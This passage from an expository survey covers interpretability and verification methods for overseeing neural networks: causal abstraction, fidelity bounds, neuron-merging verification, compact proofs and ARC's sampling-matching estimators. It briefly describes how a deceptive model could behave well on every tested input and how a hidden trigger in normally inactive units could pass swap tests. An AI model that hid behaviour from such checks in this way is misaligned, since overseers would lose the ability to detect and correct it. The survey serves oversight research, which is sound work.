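τ′(τ(state of N under ω(ω′(i)))) = τ′(state of H under ω′(i)) = state of S under i

So S is also an abstraction of N. In the example with two pairs, S could be a table that gives the answer for each of the 16 inputs and has no internal variables.

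When approximate abstractions are chained, their failure rates at most add up. If N and H disagree after 5% of interventions, and H and S after 3%, then N and S disagree after at most 8%. This holds only if N was tested against H on the interventions that ω′ produces. A single change in S may correspond to changing many variables of H at once, which a test that changed one variable at a time wouldn't cover. If the error is a distance instead of a failure rate, the error between N and H is multiplied by the factor by which τ′ stretches distances.

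A level of description can cover just part of the network. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) shows how to fit several detailed models into different parts of one coarse model. In its example, one research group has modelled hunters, squirrels, deer and berry bushes, and another has modelled wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. The coarse model has humans, predators, deer and squirrels. The second group's model is connected to it by adding wolves to eagles to get predators, and red deer to fallow deer to get deer. One can translate an intervention and then run the coarse model, or run the detailed model with that intervention and then translate the result. The error is the largest difference between the two outcomes over all choices of variables.

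An overseer could use this to place a detailed model of how a network handles passwords inside a crude model of everything else, although Schooltink and Zennaro didn't test any neural networks. They also show that several detailed models can each fit the coarse model perfectly without together determining it, because some of the coarse model's links may not be covered by any of them.

Gauderis and colleagues describe a way of moving from a coarse level to a finer one. A compressive refinement splits a model into simpler parts without changing what it computes, or changing it only within a set tolerance, and the new description must be no longer than the old one:

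description length = length of the wiring diagram + sum of the lengths of the parts

For example, suppose a model recognises an animal and its colour from 20 yes-or-no inputs, where ten inputs determine the animal and the other ten determine the colour. A single table needs 1,048,576 rows, but one table for the animal and another for the colour need 2,048 rows in total, plus a short description of how they connect. Because these maps also compose, one can refine a single part, leave the rest coarse and still trace everything back to the original network.

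This is close to what an overseer with limited compute would want, but so far it is only theory. A shorter description may be harder to understand, so Gauderis and colleagues count a refinement as an improvement only if the length it saves outweighs the difficulty it adds for the reader. They accept that this comparison is partly subjective. They also ask for a tolerance on each part, but small errors in the parts can still grow in later layers.

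The coarser an explanation is, the more networks it fits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses this to test whether an explanation of a small model carries over to a large one. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. If two networks work the same way, a network's internal representations should be no closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 1 when the two networks can't be told apart and 0 when they always can.

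Sun and Toneva tested this on networks from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, compared with 0.13 between the two. By this measure, Pythia-160M works the same way on this task as Pythia-2.8B, which is over 17 times as large, so an overseer could study only the smaller one. But making the variants requires knowing which parts of each network matter, and Sun and Toneva took that information from earlier studies of both models. For a new large model, finding those parts might use up much of the compute saved.

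### The renormalisation agenda

All of these methods need someone to decide which details to drop. Physicists face the same problem when they describe a magnet without tracking every atom, and their solution is renormalisation. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose adapting it to neural networks. (One of them is Vaintrob, whose puzzle about word counts appears near the start.) Each step of renormalisation has two parts:

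1. Coarse-grain: merge or average out the finest details.
2. Rescale: adjust the units and the strengths of the interactions so that the coarser model still gives the right large-scale measurements.

A simple example from statistics shows how this picks out the details that matter. Suppose we have a long list of independent random numbers with an average of 0.01, a standard deviation of 1 and a skewness of 1, so the distribution is lopsided. We add the numbers in groups of four and halve each sum to keep the standard deviation at 1. We then repeat this on each new list.

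| Steps | Original numbers per entry | Average | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 10.24 | 1 | 0.001 |

Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under these steps, like the average here, and irrelevant if it shrinks, like the skewness. Someone looking only at the original list would probably have kept the skewness and dropped the average, because the average was so small. The result also depends on the numbers being independent. If a few thousand of them were correlated, the skewness could last much longer.

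For a network, Greenspan and colleagues want a procedure that takes in a set of features, a notion of scale, and some measurable behaviour with an error budget. It should return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a limit on the effect of everything it discarded. They call the condition behind this limit separation of scales. If δ is any change confined to the discarded details and X is the behaviour of interest, then

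|X(with δ) − X(without δ)| ≤ ε

This has to hold even for rare or adversarial changes, so it is a much stronger requirement than low average error. If it held for a measure of deception, for example, an overseer could ignore the discarded details without worrying that they contained something dangerous.

This is a research agenda, and nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a realistic network. In physics, scale usually means distance or energy, and nearby things interact most. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates for scale in a network, including context length and the noise level in image generators, but expect that the right one, if it exists, combines several. They also don't yet know what principle should govern the rescaling, or whether networks have the special points at which many different physical systems start to behave alike. They expect separation of scales to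 hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

Earlier results suggest it will be difficult. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their parameter decomposition to meet a similar condition, but it failed under a longer search for harmful combinations. Ranking details by their variance won't work either, because a component with little variance can have most of the effect on the answer, as in the experiment that Shi and colleagues describe.

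### Confidence bounds on fidelity

Until such guarantees exist, an overseer has to estimate fidelity from a sample of interventions. Many papers report a single percentage from a few thousand swaps, often after looking at the results along the way. Asiaee makes such figures more rigorous by first requiring a precise statement of three things:

- the population of inputs
- the population of interventions, such as "swap each unit with a probability of 10%"
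- a score between 0 and 1 for each run, such as 1 if the two models disagree and 0 if they agree

Fidelity is then 1 minus the average score over both populations. If the number of runs n is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number needed to estimate fidelity to within ε either way, with a probability of error of at most δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires 3.69 / 0.0002, or about 18,400, runs. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network, although each run of a larger network takes more compute.

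The formula is not valid for someone who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good, because each check is another chance to be fooled. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, that all contain the true value with 95% probability. One can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. The simplest version spreads the 5% over all possible stopping points, giving run n a share of 6δ/(π²n²). It is expensive:

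| Error either way | Runs, if fixed in advance | Runs, if one may stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 889 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 4,172 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | about 139,400 |

Asiaee reduces the number of runs needed with a method based on betting. To test whether the true disagreement rate could be m, the method tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against m. Each run multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(score − m), where λ is the size of the bet, between −½ and ½. If the true rate is m, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 therefore rejects m with 95% confidence. If the two models never disagree, a bet of −½ against a rate of 10% multiplies the money by 1.05 each time, which takes 62 runs to reach $20. Asiaee's version starts with smaller bets and needed 64 runs for a perfect copy, compared with 889 for the simpler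 method.

The main experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 512 units in its second hidden layer. Asiaee reduced this layer to 64, 128 or 256 units, either by merging neurons with learned linear maps or by deleting the ones that varied least. (Some ways of merging neurons come with a proof that covers every input, but these did not.) Each test swapped a random selection of the remaining units between two images:

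| Method | Units kept | Fidelity, 10% of units swapped | Fidelity, 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 64 | 92.9% | 46.2% |
| Merging | 128 | 95.6% | 48.3% |
| Merging | 256 | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Deleting | 64 | 63.3% | 36.4% |
| Deleting | 128 | 91.7% | 49.3% |
| Deleting | 256 | 99.0% | 68.9% |

When 10% of the units were swapped, merging worked far better than deleting at the coarsest level, but deleting worked slightly better at the finest, so different methods may suit different levels. The betting method needed 64 runs to certify that the best surrogate had a fidelity of at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141. When half the units were swapped, no surrogate came close to 90%. A fidelity of 99% therefore means very little without knowing the size of the interventions.

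Asiaee also allows sampling aimed at likely failures. A share α of the interventions comes from where the evaluator expects failures, and the rest come from the stated population. Weighting each result by its probability in the stated population divided by its probability of being sampled keeps the average correct. With α = 0.3, a type of intervention that makes up 1% of the population could make up 31% of the runs, each with a weight of 0.033.

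Directed sampling didn't save any runs in this experiment. To certify a fidelity of at least 90%, ordinary random sampling took a median of 1,217 runs, and the two directed methods took 1,708 and 3,800. To show that a bad surrogate's fidelity was below 70%, random sampling took 88 runs, and the directed methods took 201 and 118. The bad surrogate failed on about 45% of interventions, so its failures were easy to find without directed sampling. Directed sampling should help most when failures are rare, which this experiment didn't test.

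The GPT-2 experiment instead measured how much of the model's normal behaviour came back when Asiaee restored the original activations of between 3 and 13 attention heads. It used the same kind of sentence as Sun and Toneva, in versions that disrupted the model's usual answer. Each group of heads recovered 96 to 97% of the normal behaviour, and the betting method certified at least 95% for the full set of 13 after 357 runs. This is good evidence that these heads have a large effect, but it doesn't show that anyone has a correct high-level model of what they do, because the experiment didn't include one.

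### Broken abstractions that pass the test

A confidence bound on a score can be valid even if the score misses the problem. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests more than thirty scores on ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known. The systems include gas particles and the gas laws, predators and prey, a transformer compiled from a known program, and an old microprocessor simulated at the level of transistors, logic gates and instructions. For each system, the researchers also made explanations they knew were wrong.

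Scores based on outputs, correlations or stored information often failed to distinguish right explanations from wrong ones. Scores based on interventions did much better, but not all were good enough. In six further experiments with deliberately subtle errors, interchange intervention accuracy detected the errors in only two. It compares only the final outputs, so it can miss errors in the steps in between, and it never changes the units that the explanation leaves out.

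Méloux and colleagues propose a score called causal abstraction error, which can be computed by comparing intermediate variables and changing several of them at once. The score detected four of the six errors when they left alone the units omitted from the explanation, and all six when they also overwrote those units with random values. This matters for oversight because a hidden trigger might sit in units that are inactive on every ordinary input, and an explanation could omit those units and still pass every swap test.

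The extra test can be too strict, however, because it assumes that every left-out unit should have no effect. The network that compares two pairs has a second hidden layer that carries the result to the output but has no counterpart in the high-level model. Random values in that layer would change the answer even though the abstraction is correct, so one would have to map that layer too. Random values can also push a network into states it never reaches on its own. In one of the six experiments, this raised the error of the correct explanation and made the wrong one harder to spot.

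Around 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the errors in the simulated systems. For rarer errors, the number needed grew in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share of cases in which the wrong explanation's result differs from the network's. The size of the network didn't affect this number. Refuting an explanation that is wrong in one case in a million therefore takes millions of random interventions, about as many runs as finding a one-in-a-million failure by testing the full network directly.

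## Can a smaller model carry a guarantee about the full network?

Random tests often miss rare failures because each test covers only one input. A proof can cover every input in a region at once, and it can be much easier to find for a smaller model. The guarantee covers only a stated property on stated inputs, such as "for all distances and speeds in these ranges, this score never exceeds 4". Someone also has to write the property as a formula, and nobody has a formula for "the model does not deceive its users".

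Proving such properties is NP-complete even for simple networks, so in the worst case the time a proof takes probably grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The layer-by-layer bound described earlier takes little computation but is usually far too loose. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller networks that make a proof easier while keeping it valid.

### Merging neurons so that the output never falls

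Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, shrink a network in such a way that the error can only go in one direction. If N is the target network, with a single output, then their small network N̄ satisfies, for every input x,

N̄(x) ≥ N(x)

A smaller network with this property is called an over-approximation. If N̄ never exceeds a limit on some set of inputs, N can't exceed it there either. This is true even if N̄ is a very poor approximation of N.

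N̄ comes from merging neurons, but merging is safe only if each neuron pushes the output in one direction. In an ordinary network, a neuron can raise some neurons in the next layer and lower others. Elboher and colleagues therefore replace each hidden neuron with up to four copies. All the copies receive the same inputs and so have the same value, but each keeps only some of the outgoing connections:

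- They separate the positive outgoing weights from the negative ones.
- They separate connections to neurons that raise the network's output from connections to neurons that lower it. This step starts at the output and works backwards.

The new network computes exactly the same function with up to four times as many neurons. Any two neurons of the same type in the same layer can be merged. Each outgoing weight of the merged neuron is the sum of the two old weights. Each incoming weight is the larger of the two if the neurons raise the output, and the smaller if they lower it.

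Suppose two neurons with values v₁ and v₂ raise the output through positive weights u₁ and u₂. The merged neuron has a value v̄ at least as large as either, because its incoming weights are at least as large and the values they multiply are never negative after a ReLU. (The inputs to the first layer have to be non-negative for the same reason.) Therefore

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ ≤ (u₁ + u₂) · v̄

### Spurious counterexamples and refinement

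The small network may exceed the limit on an input where the full network doesn't. Such an input is a spurious counterexample, and it means that the merging went too far. The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Merge neurons until each hidden layer has at most four.
2. Ask a verifier, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples, whether any input in the region takes the small network above the limit. If none does, the property holds for the full network.
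3. If the verifier finds such an input, run the full network on it. If the full network exceeds the limit too, this is a real failure.
4. Otherwise, separate one neuron from its group and go back to step 2.

The loop has to end, because after enough refinements the small network is identical to the full one.

In Elboher and colleagues' example, the goal is to prove that the full network's output never exceeds 4. On some input, the full network outputs 3 and the small one outputs 5. A network with one input x between 0 and 1 and three hidden neurons reproduces these numbers. The neurons' incoming weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and their outgoing weights are 2, 1 and 2. All the weights are positive, so all three neurons can merge.

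| Network | Hidden neurons | Output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 3x | 3 |
| All three merged | 1 | 5x | 5 |
| Third neuron separated | 2 | 3.5x | 3.5 |

The verifier finds that the merged network outputs 5 at x = 1, but the full network outputs 3 there, so the counterexample is spurious. The method then multiplies the change in each neuron's incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value. The products are 0, 0.25 and 0.56, so it separates the third neuron, which has the largest. The refined network's output never exceeds 3.5, which proves the limit of 4 with two hidden neurons instead of three. A limit of 10 would have needed only one neuron, and a limit of 3.2 would have needed all three.

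A refinement can lower the approximation's output on an input or leave it unchanged, but it never takes it below the full network's output. Each level is therefore at least as accurate as the one before on every input, which a larger decision tree or autoencoder doesn't guarantee.

The tests used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only 300 hidden neurons. With a limit of 20 hours per query, the results were mixed:

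| Type of property | Queries | Solved with merging | Solved without | Median time, with merging / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety properties | 90 | 58 | 35 | 17 minutes / 17.7 hours |
| Advice survives small input changes | 900 | 805 | 893 | 0.03 seconds / 15 seconds |

The median times cover only queries that both methods solved. Merging was usually much faster, but on the second type of property it failed 88 more times than the other method, possibly because every refinement needs a new query and the refined network can grow larger than the original. The networks used to settle the safety queries averaged 385 neurons, including inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the originals. They were still easier to verify, presumably because many neurons stayed merged. For the second type, the networks averaged only 104 neurons.

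Elboher and colleagues also tried a less coarse starting network, merging neurons only until the small network violated the property on some sample input. To their surprise, starting with the coarsest possible network was almost always faster.

### Provable explanations of image classifiers

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses merging and refinement to explain why a network assigned an image to its class. An explanation is a set of pixels. It is sufficient if keeping those pixels fixed guarantees the same class, however the other pixels change within a small range. The standard method starts with every pixel in the set and tries to remove them one by one, and each attempt requires a separate proof.

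In this version, the small network outputs a range for each class instead of a single number. It drops the merged neurons and gives the next layer an interval that covers everything they could have contributed, so the ranges always contain the full network's outputs. If the lowest value in the chosen class's range is above the highest value in every other class's range, the full network must choose the same class.

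The following simplified example has three inputs and two classes, and the full network chooses class 2:

| Inputs kept fixed | Network | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Full | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Coarse | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Yes |
| Only 3 | Coarse | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | No |
| Only 3 | Refined | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

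The coarse network is enough to show that input 1 doesn't matter, but showing the same for input 2 requires the refined network. If the process stops early, the explanation is larger than necessary but still valid.

On real images, Bassan and colleagues start with 10% of the neurons and add another 10% at each refinement. The average time per image fell considerably:

| Image set | Full network only | With refinement | Time saved |
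|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 208 s | 122 s | 41% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% |

Using several levels also gave smaller explanations than choosing one in advance. With 100 seconds per digit, explanations contained an average of 507 of the 784 pixels when using a network with 10% of the neurons, and 286 with 50%. The average rose to 373 with 90% because each proof took longer. Moving from coarser to finer networks gave an average of 204.

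The digit network, with 1,400 hidden neurons, and the photograph network, with about 4.2 million weights, are much larger than the ACAS Xu networks. Anchors, a popular method that relies on sampling, takes about a second or less per image, but its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the signs and 3% of the photographs. The proofs cover only very small changes in pixel values, at most 0.01 for digits and signs and 0.001 for photographs on a scale from 0 to 1, so another photograph of the same traffic sign would need its own proof.

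### Circuits that match over a whole region

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's outputs stay within a set tolerance of the full network's for every input in a region. As in the weight-sparse networks, the parts outside the circuit are held at fixed values. They combine the network and the circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input, and a verifier checks that the tolerance holds across the whole region.

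They used this check to build circuits by removing one part at a time, either a neuron (for the digits) or an image filter (for the other tasks). They compared these circuits with ones built the same way but checked only on sampled inputs. A circuit is "robust" if it stays within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Task | Robust, sampled circuits | Average parts, sampled / proved | Average time, sampled / proved |
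|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 s / 50 min |
| Digits | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 s / 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

All the proved circuits are robust by construction. On average, they needed at most about three more parts than the sampled circuits, so most sampled circuits were only slightly too small. But finding the missing parts took thousands of times as much computation as sampling.

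A second type of proof lets the omitted parts take any values they could have on inputs in the region. This partly closes the gap that Méloux and colleagues found in swap tests, which don't alter the omitted units. But the proof doesn't cover a hidden trigger that responds only to inputs outside the region.

Removing parts one at a time doesn't always give the smallest circuit. Two unneeded parts that cancel each other out will both stay, because removing either one alone breaks the circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, and they give conditions that guarantee this property.

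### Single layers of language models

The most relevant progress in 2026 for language models is in Ladner and Althoff (2026), *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, which gives proved error limits for the sparse autoencoders and transcoders described earlier. Instead of an average error, Ladner and Althoff look for a number δ such that, for every internal state h in a region and every one of the layer's outputs,

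|MLP(h) − transcoder(h)| ≤ δ

For an autoencoder, h replaces MLP(h). The verifier replaces each curved activation function with a straight line plus an interval for the error. A transcoder has only one curved step, so its 24,576 features reduce to a single 768 by 768 matrix plus an error interval. This takes about 32 times less computation than tracking every feature. A typical check of one layer of GPT-2 took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

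The limits hold but are loose. For the autoencoder at layer 1, the typical δ is below 1, but rewording a sentence can change the network's internal values by about as much. The allowed error is therefore about as large as the differences the surrogate is supposed to represent. The limits are worse at later layers. Weak proofs are only part of the reason, since direct searches also found larger errors there.

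Ladner and Althoff then trained the layer-6 autoencoder to lower the proved limit, which fell by about 90%. The new version also had fewer active features, averaging about 14. But of the 20 most active features for a sentence, they could prove for only two or three that the feature would stay in the top 20 throughout the region. This is partly due to the network itself, because GPT-2's next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym. Even a perfect surrogate would have to reflect such changes.

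These proofs are also far from covering a whole language model. Each region is built around the internal states that a sample of reworded sentences produced at that layer, with no proof that all similar sentences produce states inside it. Connecting the layers would require showing that every possible output of one block lies inside the region checked for the next. At layer 6, the region was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff also checked surrogates for larger models, including Llama 3.2 with 1.2 billion parameters, but again only one layer at a time.

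### Compact proofs

The verifiers above use a network's weights but no explanation of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation can shorten a proof about all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers' accuracy averages 99.92% over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

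A proof in this work has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain computation on the weights never gives a number above the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of running this computation on one network. The record is much longer than the theorem, so the number of arithmetic operations is a good measure of the proof's length. Proofs range in length from one that computes nothing and guarantees an accuracy of 0% to one that runs the network on every list.

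Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies between these extremes. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick below | 2.1 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the list (7, 12, 50, 31), it is enough to check lists made only of 50, 31 and 7 and lists made only of 50, 31 and 12. These lists all end in 31 because the network gives its answer at the last position. If the network is right on all of them, it is also right on the original list. This leaves around 64³ combinations to check instead of 64⁴. The proof also assumes the worst order of the numbers, which loses little accuracy because these networks hardly use position.

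Together with some reuse of intermediate results, this makes the proof about four million times shorter. But the shorter proof leaves about 790,000 lists unproved and counts them all as errors, though the networks get only about 13,000 wrong.

The sub-cubic proofs can't cover every combination of three numbers individually, so they have to use more information about how the model works. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, almost regardless of the last number in the list, and then copies what it attends to. Numbers far below the maximum get very little attention, so the proofs can treat them all as being as harmful as the worst one.

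Proving a guarantee often means finding the lowest value of a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every combination. Suppose y is 0 or 1, z is −1 or 1, f = 10 − 10y and g = 10y + z. The sum is always 10 + z, so its lowest value is 9. Adding the lowest value of f, which is 0, to the lowest value of g, which is −1, gives a lower bound of −1. This is far too low because it uses y = 1 in f and y = 0 in g. The averaging trick first moves the average of g over z, which is 10y, into f. Now f is always 10 and the rest of g is at least −1, so the lower bound is 9, the true lowest value. In the transformers, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of compute.

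The explanation came from studying one network closely, but the resulting theorems apply to all 151. An overseer could therefore rerun the same computation after a network is retrained. If the new network works differently, the proof remains valid, but the guaranteed accuracy will probably be low.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. A tight bound is evidence that the explanation is accurate, and a short proof is evidence that it is simple. Gross and colleagues found some support for the link between tight bounds and accuracy. Their sub-cubic proofs often treat the table of attention scores as if it had a single main direction. For proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter in networks where this was closer to true.

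*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the idea to networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, for example by composing two rotations. Earlier explanations of these networks left out much of their internal structure. A more complete explanation gave useful bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Failing to find a proof was also informative, because many of the remaining networks turned out not to fit the explanation.

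Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended compact proofs to an MLP. Their main network adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Previous work had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but checked the step between by running all 59², or 3,481, pairs. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP's 512 neurons approximate integrals. For a frequency k, inputs a and b, and a possible answer c, the integral is

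∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The result is largest when c is the right answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, at its own value of φ.

Measuring how well the explanation fits then becomes the standard problem of bounding the error when rectangles approximate an integral. Part of the ReLU is linear and easy to handle separately. For the rest, the slope of the curve is at most 2, so the error is at most twice the total distance from points on the curve to the centres of their rectangles. With n equal rectangles, this comes to 2π²/n. For one frequency, the neurons are about 0.054 apart, which gives roughly 116 rectangles and an error of at most 0.17. The typical size of the integral is 0.42, so the error bound is about 40% of that. The real spacing is uneven, which raises the bound to perhaps 70%. This is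 crude but still informative, because it is below 100%. The computation grows in proportion to the number of weights, rather than the number of weights times the number of inputs.

### Why small unstructured errors ruin short proofs

An explanation of a trained network almost always leaves small errors that look like noise, and a proof has to account for the worst case these errors could produce. Gross and colleagues treat this as the main obstacle to compact proofs, and it appears even in the tiny transformers they study.

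In these transformers, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. One direction in the product is about 600 times as strong as the next, so a proof can keep that direction and bound the rest. But computing the full product takes time, so a shorter proof would simplify each matrix before multiplying. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy was too low to be useful.

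Suppose, for example, that each matrix has leftover entries of size ε with random signs. The transformers have an internal width of 32, so every entry in the product of the four leftovers is a sum of 32³, or 32,768, terms of size ε⁴. Because the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √32,768, or 181, times ε⁴. A proof that uses only the size of the entries must allow for all the terms having the same sign, so its limit is 32,768 times ε⁴, about 181 times too high. For a width of 4,096, the limit would be about 260,000 times too high.

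Even an unimportant part can ruin a proof in this way. The transformers have a direct path from input to output that skips the attention head and contributes almost nothing. When one proof simplified this path and used a standard limit for the remainder, it guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, or fewer than 60 of the 16.8 million lists. A better limit, based only on how much the remainder can change the ranking of the answers, raised this to 63%.

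The errors cancel in practice, but a proof has to show that they do. The obvious way is to multiply out the matrices, which is the computation the short proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers. They suggest that future work might assume typical errors instead of worst-case errors, which would turn the guarantee into an estimate.

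## Can behaviour be estimated from the weights at a chosen cost?

For some networks with random weights, researchers can estimate the average output from the weights alone, with less computation than sampling needs. Nobody has yet managed this for a trained network of useful size. An estimate can be wrong because it may assume that small errors cancel as they usually do, whereas a compact proof has to allow for the worst case.

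Most of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a "catastrophe detector", a program C that returns 1 if the output of a model M is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The average of C(M(x)) over the inputs x is the probability that M causes a catastrophe, and a developer could train M to lower that probability. But estimating it by sampling takes far too long when catastrophes are rare.

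Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose C returns 1 only if three independent conditions hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, while waiting for a catastrophe takes about 10¹⁸. But this estimate is only valid if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be a trillion times higher.

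### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It concerns an estimator that receives a network's weights, an explanation of the network's structure, and a tolerance ε. The explanation can be about as long as the weights, and no human needs to understand it. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation, such that for every ε:

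- the estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² forward passes
- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output
- it is "mechanistic", as described below.

Sampling already meets the first two conditions. With ε = 0.01, it takes 10,000 forward passes, and the typical error is 1% of the output's standard deviation. An overseer can trade accuracy against compute by choosing the tolerance ε, just as they would by choosing a level of a graded approximation.

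This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts, c and x. The estimator receives a random c and has to average over x, so one short explanation has to work for a huge number of values of c.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks have no structure to exploit. Suppose a network's output depends on just ten input bits, and its values on the 1,024 combinations are arbitrary. An estimator with time to evaluate 512 of them can do only slightly better than sampling. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on highly structured ones, such as trained networks, but this is a hope that doesn't follow from the conjecture.

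### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, gives a working rule: never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule is needed because a deceptive model may behave well on every input that anyone tests. It also applies to parts of the network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, an estimate can't rely on them being correlated on other inputs.

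An example from number theory shows the difference. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) has a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The number 12, or 2 × 2 × 3, has three prime factors, so its score is −1. The task is to estimate the average score.

Suppose that, of 1,000 random numbers checked, 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. Sampling divides by 1,000 and estimates the average as 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts at 0, because there is no known reason to favour either score, and treats the scores of different numbers as independent. The 1,000 results therefore don't change its estimate of 0 for the rest, so it divides 40 by all 2³⁰ numbers and gives 0.00000004. If the scores really behave like coin tosses, the true average is around 0.00003 in size, and the sampling error is about a thousand times the mechanistic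 error.

The estimator assumes this independence, which according to ARC's account would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis actually implies something weaker than independence, but it is enough here because it means that the total score up to N grows at most slightly faster than √N.

The rule can also produce very inaccurate estimates. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all of its 2ⁿ possible inputs. An estimator with an unhelpful explanation starts with an estimate of 0 for the average output and checks 100 inputs. The rule requires it to return 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 when n is large, while sampling correctly returns 1. ARC answers that such regular behaviour must have a reason, which a good explanation would include. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle.

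### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main method tracks statistics of the activations, called cumulants, through the network layer by layer, instead of following individual inputs. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The highest order tracked, K, sets the level of approximation.

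A single ReLU unit is enough to show how the levels work. Suppose its input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone who knows only the mean would calculate ReLU(0), which is 0. Someone who also knows the variance can assume a normal distribution with density φ, which gives an average output of

∫₀^∞ x · φ(x) dx = 1/√(2π) = 0.399

This is exact if the input really is normal. If it isn't, but is symmetric around zero, the fourth and sixth cumulants supply the next corrections:

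average output ≈ 0.399 × (1 − κ₄/24 + κ₆/240)

An input spread evenly between −√3 and √3 also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but its κ₄ is −1.2 and its κ₆ is 6.86.

| Cumulants tracked | Estimate, normal input | Estimate, evenly spread input |
|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 0 | 0 |
| Up to order 2 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Up to order 4 | 0.399 | 0.419 |
| Up to order 6 | 0.399 | 0.430 |
| True average | 0.399 | 0.433 |

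Higher levels aren't always better. Going up to order 8 would give 0.436, which is about as far off as order 6.

For a whole network, the method works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input. For standard normal inputs, every variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each weight matrix, multiply the cumulants by the weights. This step is exact.
3. At each activation function, use a series like the one above to calculate the new cumulants, and drop everything above order K.
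4. At the output, report the mean.

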